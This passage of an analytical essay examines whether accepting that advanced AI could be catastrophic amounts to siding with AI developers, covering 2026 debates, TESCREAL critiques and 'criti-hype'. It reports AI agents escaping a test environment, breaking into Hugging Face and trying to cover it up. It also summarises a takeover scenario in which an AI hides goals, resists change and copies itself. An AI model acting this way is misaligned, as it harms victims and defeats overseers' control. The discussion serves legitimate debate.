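# Does conceding that advanced AI could be catastrophic mean siding with AI developers?

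## The dispute, the people in it, and what "conceding" and "siding" can mean

Some people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Critics of those companies disagree about how to treat the warning. Some hold that anyone who accepts it is repeating the industry's sales talk and so helping the industry, whatever they intend. Others reply that the danger can be real no matter who profits from talking about it, and that if it is real, it is a reason to stop the companies.

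The dispute was most intense in September 2026, mostly on the American left. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning of human extinction, and within days left-wing outlets were publishing opposing responses. On 14 September, Futrelle (2026) argued in The Nation, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, that people should be afraid and that AI should be regulated aggressively. The same day, Lennard (2026) argued in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that talk of apocalypse distracts people from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. The news site Zeteo commissioned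 an essay from each side. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argued that the threat is real, and a day later Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that such stories attract press coverage and impress investors. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, Richard Seymour dismissed the warnings on 16 September in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Leigh Phillips defended them the next day in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

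### What the catastrophe would be

These writers disagree about the catastrophic premise, the claim that advanced AI could cause harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. The premise comes in several forms, and people who reject one often accept another.

In the best-known story, a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task) escapes control. Seymour thinks the story is a fantasy but sets it out fairly in Jacobin. It starts from a point he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a machine can gain abilities without good goals. Training might leave the AI with a goal its designers never intended, such as staying switched on. The AI would then have a reason to hide that goal until it could act on it. It would also have reasons to survive, to stop anyone from changing the goal, to grow more capable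 and to gather resources, since all of these help with nearly any goal. When it defected, it might copy itself onto other computers, seize weapons laboratories or military systems, and perhaps hire humans to do the rest.

Seymour objects that a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) has no more goals than a thermostat has. He says "goal" is a researcher's shorthand for a regular pattern in the output, and that the catastrophe story works only by treating this shorthand as a cause that can produce further goals. The objection is serious, but it settles less than he wants, because a thermostat heats the room without wishing to. In practice, what matters is whether a system built to finish long tasks will take steps nobody asked for, such as getting around restrictions or covering its tracks, and people can check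 that by observing what it does. In the Hugging Face case, as Futrelle recounts, some 1,200 agents planned the break-in and the attempted cover-up on message boards they had built without permission. Futrelle allows that agents feel nothing and only act as though they do. The incident was a long way from extinction, but whether the agents "really" had goals made no difference to Hugging Face.

In the second form, humans use AI to do the harm. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes one version of this fear, in which terrorists, criminals and psychopaths have free access to technologies of mass destruction. Some people hold this view instead of the first. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some humans using it to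 oppress, hurt and kill others.

In the third form, harms accumulate until people can no longer reverse them, with no villain and no moment of escape. Wright (2026) reports in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* that an OpenAI researcher described something close to this in September 2026, warning that runaway industrial growth could leave the planet unfit to live on.

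Hype critics mostly dispute the scenario in which a superintelligence escapes human control. Someone can doubt that a machine will turn on its makers and still think AI could do great harm, as Franzen does. But the critics' opponents sometimes respond by pointing to misuse, as if anyone who doubts the escape scenario must also doubt that AI could do great harm.

### Four groups

The developers are the companies that build the most capable models, and their executives. Many of these executives warn about their own products. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs and governments to "pace" the most advanced work and wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, as Franzen reports.

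Safety researchers study how to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, and they work both at AI developers and outside them. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten percent. Nate Soares, who wrote the first of the Zeteo essays, works outside the companies. Some researchers move between the two. Futrelle mentions two who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind that September for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

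Hype critics hold that people exaggerate AI's powers and that its present harms deserve the attention. According to Phillips's summary in Jacobin, *The AI Con* (2025), by the computational linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes AI as elaborate autocomplete and the talk of extinction as a scam. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that companies market faulty systems as superintelligent, and that this results in regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve the firms they should restrain. Other hype critics focus less on what AI can do than on what it is already doing. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc. The word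 "autocomplete" is hard to reconcile with agents that coordinate a break-in, but a hype critic could drop it and still maintain that warnings help the companies, which is a separate claim and the one at issue here.

The fourth group, industry figures who deny the danger, gets less attention than it should. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, give the example of Andrew Ng, a researcher on leading systems who has set aside worries about advanced AI because he considers the future too uncertain. They separate "denialism", which treats the danger as negligible, from "skepticism", which grants some danger but doubts its extent. They are partisan (they sort the doubters "by the type of mistaken thinking involved"), but the distinction is worth keeping. A few prominent people fit neither label, because they accept something very like the catastrophic premise but are not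 troubled by it. According to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

Journalists often reduce the dispute to two sides. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) challenge this stereotype of "Ethics" against "Alignment". They find that the underlying disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable AI is, but that both sides support many of the same policies and think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. Each side includes people on the political left and right.

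### How the split opened, 2021 to 2023

Hype critics' best-known phrase comes from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote in late 2020 and published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that stitches words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), they warned of large language models' financial and environmental costs and tendency to promote racism, and Google fired Gebru, then co-lead of its ethical AI team, for writing the paper. Fortune (2023) says only that the paper contributed to the firing. Either way, hype criticism began with a quarrel between researchers and a developer. Also in 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

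In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed in the first days, and over 30,000 eventually did. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among other research.

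Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper and was by then at Hugging Face, told a reporter that the letter set out "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Bender, another co-author, objected that the letter fed the hype while claiming to point out dangers. On 31 March all four co-authors replied together in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They argued that AI's harms are already happening and result from what people and corporations do with it, and they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. According to a longer extract in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as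 watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

So the accusation of serving the powerful was already in place, and its target was a letter that asked developers to stop work.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the signatories of a one-sentence statement held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, and the heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with more than 350 others. The statement committed them to nothing in particular, whereas the March signatories had wanted something specific that would delay developers and cost them money. Altman's and Hassabis's signatures were the best evidence yet for anyone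 already inclined to think that extinction talk suits the industry.

### Degrees of conceding

To "concede" that AI could be catastrophic can mean at least four things, and they do not come as a package.

A person may grant only that catastrophe is possible in principle. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, which sympathizes with the critics of present harms, grants about this much when it advises against dismissing the nightmare scenarios out of hand. Conceding that a catastrophe is possible obliges nobody to act, just as conceding that an asteroid could strike next week does not.

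A stronger concession is that catastrophe is probable enough to act on, which someone can believe while still thinking it unlikely. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eighty million, and most governments would spend a good deal to avoid that. The standard objection, which Bristow and colleagues record among the complaints of the "Ethics" side, is that people assign probabilities to such scenarios without evidence, so multiplying them by a huge death toll gives a large number that is also without evidence. That objection is fair against anyone who treats Hubinger's ten percent as a measurement, and equally fair against anyone who is confident the probability is zero.

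People who concede that AI could be catastrophic may also disagree about how soon. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. Timing is separate from probability, since someone might put the chance of disaster at one in three and expect it in eighty years, or think it very improbable but possible next spring. The date matters a great deal to the argument about who benefits. A warning about a machine that is many decades away does little to promote this year's products, but a warning about one that is two versions away also makes the version on sale seem impressive.

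The last and strongest concession is that the dangerous technology is unavoidable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attributes this belief to the industry's "prophets", who think that superintelligence is coming regardless and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Seymour describes the same reasoning as a motive for building, on the grounds that if the conscientious hold back, somebody worse will get there first.

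Believing that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if built is different from believing that it will be built, though the two are easy to confuse. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a conditional. One can be almost sure that the conditional is true and also think that people are able not to build superintelligence. Anyone who campaigns for a ban has to think so. Many of the gloomiest people in the dispute therefore refuse to concede that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, which is the concession that would most help a developer's case.

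### Senses of siding

"Siding" is just as vague. In its weakest sense, it means sharing a belief. Many disputes start from a fact that both sides accept. A union organizer and a mine owner, for example, may both believe that the gas in the mine is explosive without being allies.

In a second sense, a person sides with developers by doing things that help them, perhaps without knowing it. Most serious versions of the accusation use this sense. Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, wrote that doomsaying is everywhere, which is exactly how OpenAI wants it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extends the charge to people outside the companies. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames "doomers", whom he calls "nominally independent" of the big AI firms, for hype that may have made the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, so aggressive in demanding AI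 for military use. By Marcus's account, Amodei resisted having Anthropic's AI used for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, Hegseth turned on him, and Altman signed the contract instead. If the hype had the effect Marcus suspects, it hurt one developer and helped another.

A third sense of siding is depending on developers for money or work. Hubinger draws a salary from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute received about €3.5 million from Elon Musk's foundation in 2021, its largest listed donation that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk cofounded OpenAI but had left on bad terms. Such ties are a reason to look harder at what someone says, but they are a poor definition of siding. Mitchell worked for an AI company when she criticized the March letter, and no one considers her an industry mouthpiece. Many people who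 accept the danger take no money from developers.

Finally, a person can side with developers by backing the policies they want. Gebru told Democracy Now! that the companies are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". Someone who accepts the danger and supports self-regulation is helping them get it. Garrison Lovely also accepts existential risks (extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects), but opposes the developers on policy. Lovely's remedy, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), is to take on the industry's concentrated power.

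### The siding claim as an argument

With these meanings apart, the siding claim can be written out in steps.

1. Developers say that their product could be catastrophic.
2. Whoever accepts this repeats what developers say.
3. Repetition benefits developers.
4. So whoever accepts it sides with developers, whatever they intend.

The words "whatever they intend" matter because Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Coxon insisted, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that "This is not a marketing stunt", which answered a charge of lying but did not address the charge about effects.

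The first premise is true of many developers and false of some, as Ng shows. The word "repeats" is a weak point in the second, because it suggests that the idea started with the companies. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, does call extinction a story the industry has imposed. But by Seymour's own account, fears of this kind were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. The founders took up an idea that philosophers had already worked out. A person who now accepts it may have got it from Bostrom, from Hinton or from reading about Hugging Face, and can accept it without broadcasting it.

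A version of the third premise has good support. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of extinction can benefit technology companies by making their products look powerful, steering regulation, attracting recruits and investment, and drawing attention away from matters such as copyright and surveillance. They conclude that well-meaning academics and campaigners *can* promote corporate interests without intending to. Because this claim is only about what sometimes happens, a single clear case would establish it.

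The siding claim requires far more. It covers everyone who accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic, including people who demand that the companies close. For it to be true, the warning must help the companies' sales more than it hurts them by bringing on lawsuits, regulators and bans. The claim also depends on an unstated premise that benefiting someone means siding with them, which is false on any ordinary understanding. For example, workers who strike at one carmaker benefit its competitors, but they are not siding with those competitors.

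Bernie Sanders is a useful test case. In July 2026 a writer in The Nation (2026) accused the senator of responding to narratives the industry spreads to exaggerate its products and distract from their effects, and contrasted him with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who, the writer said, listens to independent experts and victims. This complaint concerns belief and effects, but not dependence. On policy, Phillips reports in Jacobin that in early September Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime. Sanders does share Amodei's belief that advanced AI could be dangerous. But to show that he is on Amodei's side, a critic would have to show that developers gain more from a senator calling their product dangerous than they stand to lose from the law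 he wants to pass because of that danger.

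## Whether people who warn about AI and people who promote it share the same beliefs

Sanders and Amodei both believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think that people who warn about AI and people who promote it have much more in common than that. In the sixth chapter of *The AI Con*, they call these groups "doomers" and "boosters" and describe them as "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the resulting technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be good for people in the end "if we play our cards right". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quoted the passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list published on 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned.

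If people who warn about AI and people who promote it do share the same beliefs, the case that conceding the danger means siding with developers becomes much stronger. A politician who repeats the warning would also be adopting the outlook that justifies the companies' whole business. Bender and colleagues make a similar argument about policymakers, who they think are falling for what is "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech".

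### Taking the coin apart

Both groups believe AI could become extremely powerful. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could arrive within a year or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, expects machines at least that capable.

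Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, then correct that to "we'd say even nonexistent". Their book went to press in late 2024, according to a review in the design magazine Eye, when that judgment was easier to defend. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bender and colleagues still repeated the claim in September, and recommended an essay by Eryk Salvaggio that disputes whether OpenAI's models "escaped containment". "Escaped" may be the wrong word, but the agents did get into Hugging Face.

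Bender and Hanna are right that many people who warn about superintelligence would like to have it eventually, a point their opponents tend to skip over. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building it "anytime soon would be a death sentence", but he limited that claim to modern methods and the present state of understanding. Kat Woods, another guest on the podcast, was more explicit. She thinks people should wait to build it until they know how to do so safely, rather than never build it.

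Soares and Woods accept a version of "beneficial, if we play our cards right", but the shared wording means little because so much depends on what playing our cards right involves. Amodei wrote in January that with decisive and careful action "our odds are good". For Soares, it means not building advanced AI for now, and possibly not for a long time.

People who warn about AI and people who promote it differ on whether its development is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of helping the industry on their book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They beg readers to weigh their arguments when deciding whether to stop the race to superintelligence, so they clearly think people can stop it. They also say they told Altman and Musk, before the two cofounded OpenAI, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.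 They say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. These are their own, flattering recollections, but they fit what Yudkowsky was saying in public long before the book. He refused to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, and called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. His position was already public when Bender and Hanna wrote their chapter.

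Another passage from the chapter, which Eye quotes, may partly explain why Bender and Hanna attributed inevitability to the doomers. People who cared about humanity's future, they write, would be working to build political will to cut carbon emissions, and instead there is "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that consume more and more energy. That is a fair complaint about a company that warns of extinction while building data centers, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who wants the dash to stop. The halt he wants would save a good deal of electricity. The word "doomer" covers both Yudkowsky and such a company, and Bender and Hanna move from one to the other without noticing.

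People who think superintelligence is a fantasy may also see little difference between those who want to ban it and those who want to build it, because both groups take it seriously. Similarly, Luther and the Pope have nearly everything in common from an atheist's point of view. But the difference between wanting to ban superintelligence and wanting to build it matters when someone drafts a law.

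### The man who comes closest to holding all three

Amodei's January essay fits Bender and Hanna's description very well. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He argues that if one company held back, its competitors would finish the work almost as soon. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them not to. He calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He also expects the country of geniuses and thinks the odds are good, so he holds all three parts of the belief.

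He does not accept the name "doomer", though. His essay begins by asking people to avoid "doomerism", which he defines as both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He blames some of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 and 2024 for using sensational language and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought the essay good in many respects, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he objected to its treatment of people who warn more plainly. People who warn about AI and people who promote it spend a lot of time arguing with each other about the beliefs they are said to share.

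Amodei's reasoning about inevitability also has a weakness. He faults pessimists for treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as definitive proof that AI will seek power. His case that countries cannot agree to stop is the same kind of argument, yet he is much more confident in it than in theirs. Predicting what governments will do when they are frightened enough is surely no easier than predicting what a trained model will do.

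By September Amodei had changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Axios reported this on 12 September under the headline *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has also wanted AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors.

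This is a real but limited change from "fundamentally untenable". Amodei no longer claims that nobody can affect the speed of AI development. But he promises that "progress will still seem fast", and someone can support slowing down while still believing that advanced AI is bound to come. As far as the essay shows, he still believes this, and Soares still disagrees with him about it.

### The argument from common origins

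Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres take another route to a similar conclusion. They look at where the beliefs came from. In 2023 they coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies, and in April 2024 they published the full argument in the journal First Monday as "The TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for

- transhumanism, the wish to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits;
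- Extropianism, an optimistic and libertarian branch of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform the world;
- cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe;
- rationalism, here meaning the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason;
- effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good;
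- longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern.

In an abstract reproduced by their research institute, DAIR, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideas drive much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. They trace the values behind the effort to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized people and centralize power.

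The evidence is mostly about where the ideas came from, and some of it is solid. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes the later steps that led to AI safety. Early transhumanists wanted to become a new posthuman species, spread through space, and run computer simulations containing trillions of people. They needed very advanced technology for this, above all superintelligence, but soon saw that it might kill everyone. Banning the technology, roughly what the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in Wired in 2000, would have meant giving up the utopia too. So, Torres argues, Bostrom and Yudkowsky set out to make superintelligence safe enough to deliver that utopia, and the field of AI safety grew from their work.

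On this view, worry about extinction began as part of the effort to build advanced AI and was never opposed to it. Torres calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist", because posthumans would replace humans. The two groups also have personal ties. In 2023 Altman publicly credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously.

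Much of Torres's history is accurate, but it gets one important step wrong, the meaning of "existential risk." Torres says that Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 to mean any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans, so that failing to build the technology would count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition does include a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and Torres is right that a transhumanist can count a missed utopia as such a loss. But the definition also includes annihilation, so someone who wants to avoid being killed by a machine is using the term correctly, even if they find planet-sized computers silly.

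The paper's thesis is also narrower than its use in argument suggests. It concerns what drives the race to build AGI, not the beliefs of everyone who fears the result. Globaia, which adapted the paper's account of the ideologies for general readers, notes that not everyone associated with them holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. Hinton came to his fears after a career in neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15 percent, and she is not known to share transhumanist hopes such as mind uploading.

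People who warn about AI and people who promote it can share intellectual origins and still disagree now. DAIR quotes Torres's observation that effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future, but their disagreement about the next ten years matters more to anyone alive today. The clearest case of this split is Yudkowsky, who founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, decided that it would probably be lethal, and now campaigns to prevent it. His biography confirms Torres's account of the origins, but it is also a good reason not to infer his present position from them.

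Gebru and Torres's recommendations are also closer to Yudkowsky's demands than to Amodei's. They urge researchers to stop attempting AGI and to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols to match. Torres opposes superintelligence outright. If the values behind superintelligence are as bad as the paper claims, even one that worked as intended would be a disaster, which gives people another reason to stop the companies. The argument weakens the belief that AI will be beneficial if handled well but has little effect on the belief that AI could be dangerous.

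### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Benzene is a ring, even though daydreams are a bad source of chemistry. A better example comes from eugenics itself. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation while trying to show that human qualities are inherited and that people they considered superior should breed. That is a reason to be suspicious of their conclusions about people, but not of their formula for correlation, which critics of eugenics also use.

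Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about money. Whether or not talk of danger is profitable, "that doesn’t affect whether the danger is real". They say people have to study the technology, not the executives, to find out. The logic is correct, but most people cannot assess an argument about how machine goals form during training. They rely on others who say they can, so it is reasonable to ask how those others reached their beliefs.

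A little probability theory helps to show how much the answer can change. After hearing a warning, a person's odds that the danger is real should be

odds after = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If the people giving the warning would do so nine times in ten when the danger is real and three times in ten when it is not, their warning triples the odds to 1 to 3, and the probability rises to 25 percent. Now suppose a critic shows that these people would have given the warning nine times in ten either way, because it suits their ideology or their finances. The warning is then no evidence of danger, and the probability returns to 10 percent.

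Showing that a warning about AI has a bad origin normally returns people to what they thought before they heard it, and does not reduce their estimate of the danger to zero. To lower that estimate further, a critic would have to show that the warning is more likely if AI is safe than if it is dangerous. An ideology that produces warnings whatever the facts makes the warning equally likely in both cases.

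An essay published by the Social Science Research Council could be used to argue that the warnings would have come whether or not AI was dangerous. In the stories told by futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, utopia follows a period of upheaval, and the essay finds the same structure in much Judeo-Christian writing about the end of the world. People raised on that pattern might see an apocalypse in any powerful technology. If so, their foreboding is poor evidence of danger. But the pattern fits Kurzweil much better than Soares, whose story ends with everyone dead and no utopia. The suspicion also applies only to testimony, so it gives no reason to discount the logs from the Hugging Face break-in.

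Critics could also make more of how people came to believe that AI is dangerous. Thousands have signed warnings about it, but if most of them got the idea from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, or from friends who had, their signatures represent something closer to a few independent opinions than to thousands. Torres's history is useful here because it gives readers a reason to discount agreement within one social circle and to give more weight to people who reached the conclusion from elsewhere, as Hinton did.

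None of this supports Ball's preferred version of the argument, in which the story of extinction comes from the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they and others with no corporate incentives were giving the warning years before these companies existed. That is a good answer to Ball, but it doesn't answer Torres, because the people who gave those early warnings are the people Torres is writing about.

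### How danger becomes a reason to build

There is one line of reasoning that does lead from accepting the danger to helping a developer, and it deserves more attention than the coin. It runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. Such an AI could be catastrophic, and a careless builder is more likely to cause the catastrophe than a careful one.
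3. Whoever is at the front will have the most say in how things turn out.
4. This company is more careful than its rivals.
5. So this company should build it, and should try to get there first.

The danger in premise 2 turns an ordinary business plan into a duty. A talented engineer who believes the premises has a moral reason to join the company, and an investor can tell himself that he is protecting humanity. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that venture capitalists and technologists build the reduction of existential risk into their bets and then present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty rather than a gamble. This reasoning certainly influenced founders, but the paper, which is theoretical and based on statements by leading figures in the field, does not measure whether it ever influenced an investor.

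Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May of that year he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They cofounded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

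Anthropic's version is more careful. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he describes the dilemma they have faced since. He argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. They chose what he calls a middle way: build carefully, succeed commercially, and make safety something companies compete on, in a "race to the top". This requires Anthropic to stay close enough to the front that its rivals want to copy it, though it does not strictly have to win.

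The trouble with premise 4 is that anyone can believe it. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. Each time, the result was another competitor. Defenders of Altman and Amodei can each say their man was right, but they cannot easily say that the race slowed down. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that Amodei's work on scaling at OpenAI led to the large language models that everyone is now racing to improve. Amodei would answer that others would have got there nearly as fast, which nobody can test.

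Critics distrusted AI developers' opinion of themselves well before this. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the one-sentence statement on extinction, warned readers against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". One can accept that AI is dangerous and still make this objection, which is stronger if the danger is real.

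The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is a blunter reply. By itself, it rejects the conclusion without identifying which premise is wrong, and a defender of Anthropic could agree that the product should not exist but regret that it will. The magazine is more helpful in the subtitle, where it asks why "we" are "giving ruthless private companies such power". This denies premise 1, because people can only give a power that they are able to withhold. Calling the companies "ruthless" also denies premise 4.

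The denial of premise 1 matters most, and its strength depends on who is choosing. The premise is plausible for a single company, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind would carry on if Anthropic closed tomorrow. It is much less plausible for governments acting together, since they could close all three. The argument for building first relies on an unstated step from the claim that one company cannot prevent advanced AI to the claim that nobody can. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced is based on the assumption that a legislature can prevent it, at least within its own country.

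Amodei anticipated this, and in his January essay he says there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement with authoritarian countries. Yet a few lines later he proposes slowing those countries down for several years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, and he says in a footnote that such controls "appear to mostly just work". If a few democracies can hold back a rival superpower by controlling the supply of chips, they have at least the beginning of a way to enforce an agreement. It may not be enough, because slowing a country for a few years is easier than stopping it for good, and Scientific American notes that the massive computing infrastructure behind these systems complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown. But someone who thinks chip controls work has to explain why those controls could help in a race but not help enforce a halt.

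A person could also accept premise 1 and still hold that nobody may build a machine with a real chance of killing everyone, even if a rival would build a worse one. Most people similarly think a doctor may not assist at a torture session, even to keep it mild. Amodei would presumably reply that a doctor who refuses avoids complicity but leaves the prisoner worse off. This is an old dispute in ethics, and people on both sides of it can believe that advanced AI is dangerous.

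## Whether warnings of disaster help sell AI

Repeating a developer's warning can help the developer only if the warning itself benefits the developer. Critics usually say the benefit is commercial. In their view, a statement that AI could kill everyone advertises AI, and people who repeat it are providing free advertising.

### Two meanings of "criti-hype"

Lee Vinsel's 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* criticizes academics, journalists and filmmakers who repeated a technology company's claim that its product would transform everything, and changed only the outcome, from wonderful to terrible. Critics of social media, for instance, said that platforms could steer people's behavior almost at will, which is roughly what the companies had been telling advertisers. Such critics rely on hype because they need the inflated claim to have something to be alarmed about, and they also add to it,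 since an alarmed professor makes the claim more believable.

By autumn 2026 some writers were using the word with a different meaning. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". In Jacobin, Richard Seymour applies it similarly to an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity.

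Jones's sense of the term applies only to AI companies and their staff, while Vinsel's could also apply to Bernie Sanders and anyone else who accepts the catastrophic premise. The claim that conceding the danger means siding with developers therefore depends on Vinsel's sense. In both senses, though, the description of the technology has to be inflated, so an accurate description isn't hype, however frightening it is. A critic therefore has to find out what the machine can do before calling a warning criti-hype. Jones at least tries to do this, by asserting that there is no evidence of AI systems improving themselves.

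### How fear might turn into money

The sales argument has three steps:

1. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that AI is extremely powerful.
2. If AI is that powerful, whoever controls it has something worth a great deal.
3. So customers want to use it, and investors want to own part of it.

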